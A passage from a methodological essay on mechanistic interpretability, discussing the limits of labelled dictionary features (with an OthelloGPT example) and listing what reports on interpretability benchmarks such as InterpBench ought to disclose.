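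The labelled features still depend on the researchers' assumptions. Makelov and colleagues chose the attributes from an earlier analysis of the circuit and acknowledge that this choice influences many of their results, especially on editing. Each feature also has the same strength whenever it applies. This suits names, which are either present or absent, but not quantities that vary continuously. The sentences follow fixed templates, so success on them is little evidence of success on open-ended text.

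Some wrong attributes would show up in the dictionary. If the activations don't encode an attribute linearly, its features shrink towards zero as the data grows. In OthelloGPT, the features for a black disc and a white disc on the same square would come out almost identical, because each would average over "mine" and "yours". If the researchers leave out an attribute that the task needs, the rebuilt activations should do worse on the first test. But the list could omit a feature with no role in the task without affecting any of the scores.

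### What a benchmark report should disclose

A benchmark's name doesn't always identify what researchers scored. Gupta and colleagues compared methods mainly on 16 InterpBench networks, Geng and colleagues used ten, and Khan and colleagues used 84. Readers can judge a result, and rescore it after a correction, if the report discloses:

- where each entry in the key came from, which tests it passed, and which intervention those tests used
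- whether the key lists components, connections, directions or behaviours, and how the researchers converted outputs that came in another form
- how well the model performs the task or expresses the behaviour, and how much results vary between seeds and training methods
- which rival keys the builder considered, and every method's score under each one that remains admissible
- for methods close in the ranking, how many items they dispute, how many of those the builder tested and how many were wrong
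- who judged unexpected findings, and whether they knew which method had produced them
- which methods helped to build or correct the key, since these may share its errors
- every method's full output, item by item
- a version number and date for the key, the models and the scoring code, with a log of corrections and old results rescored after each one
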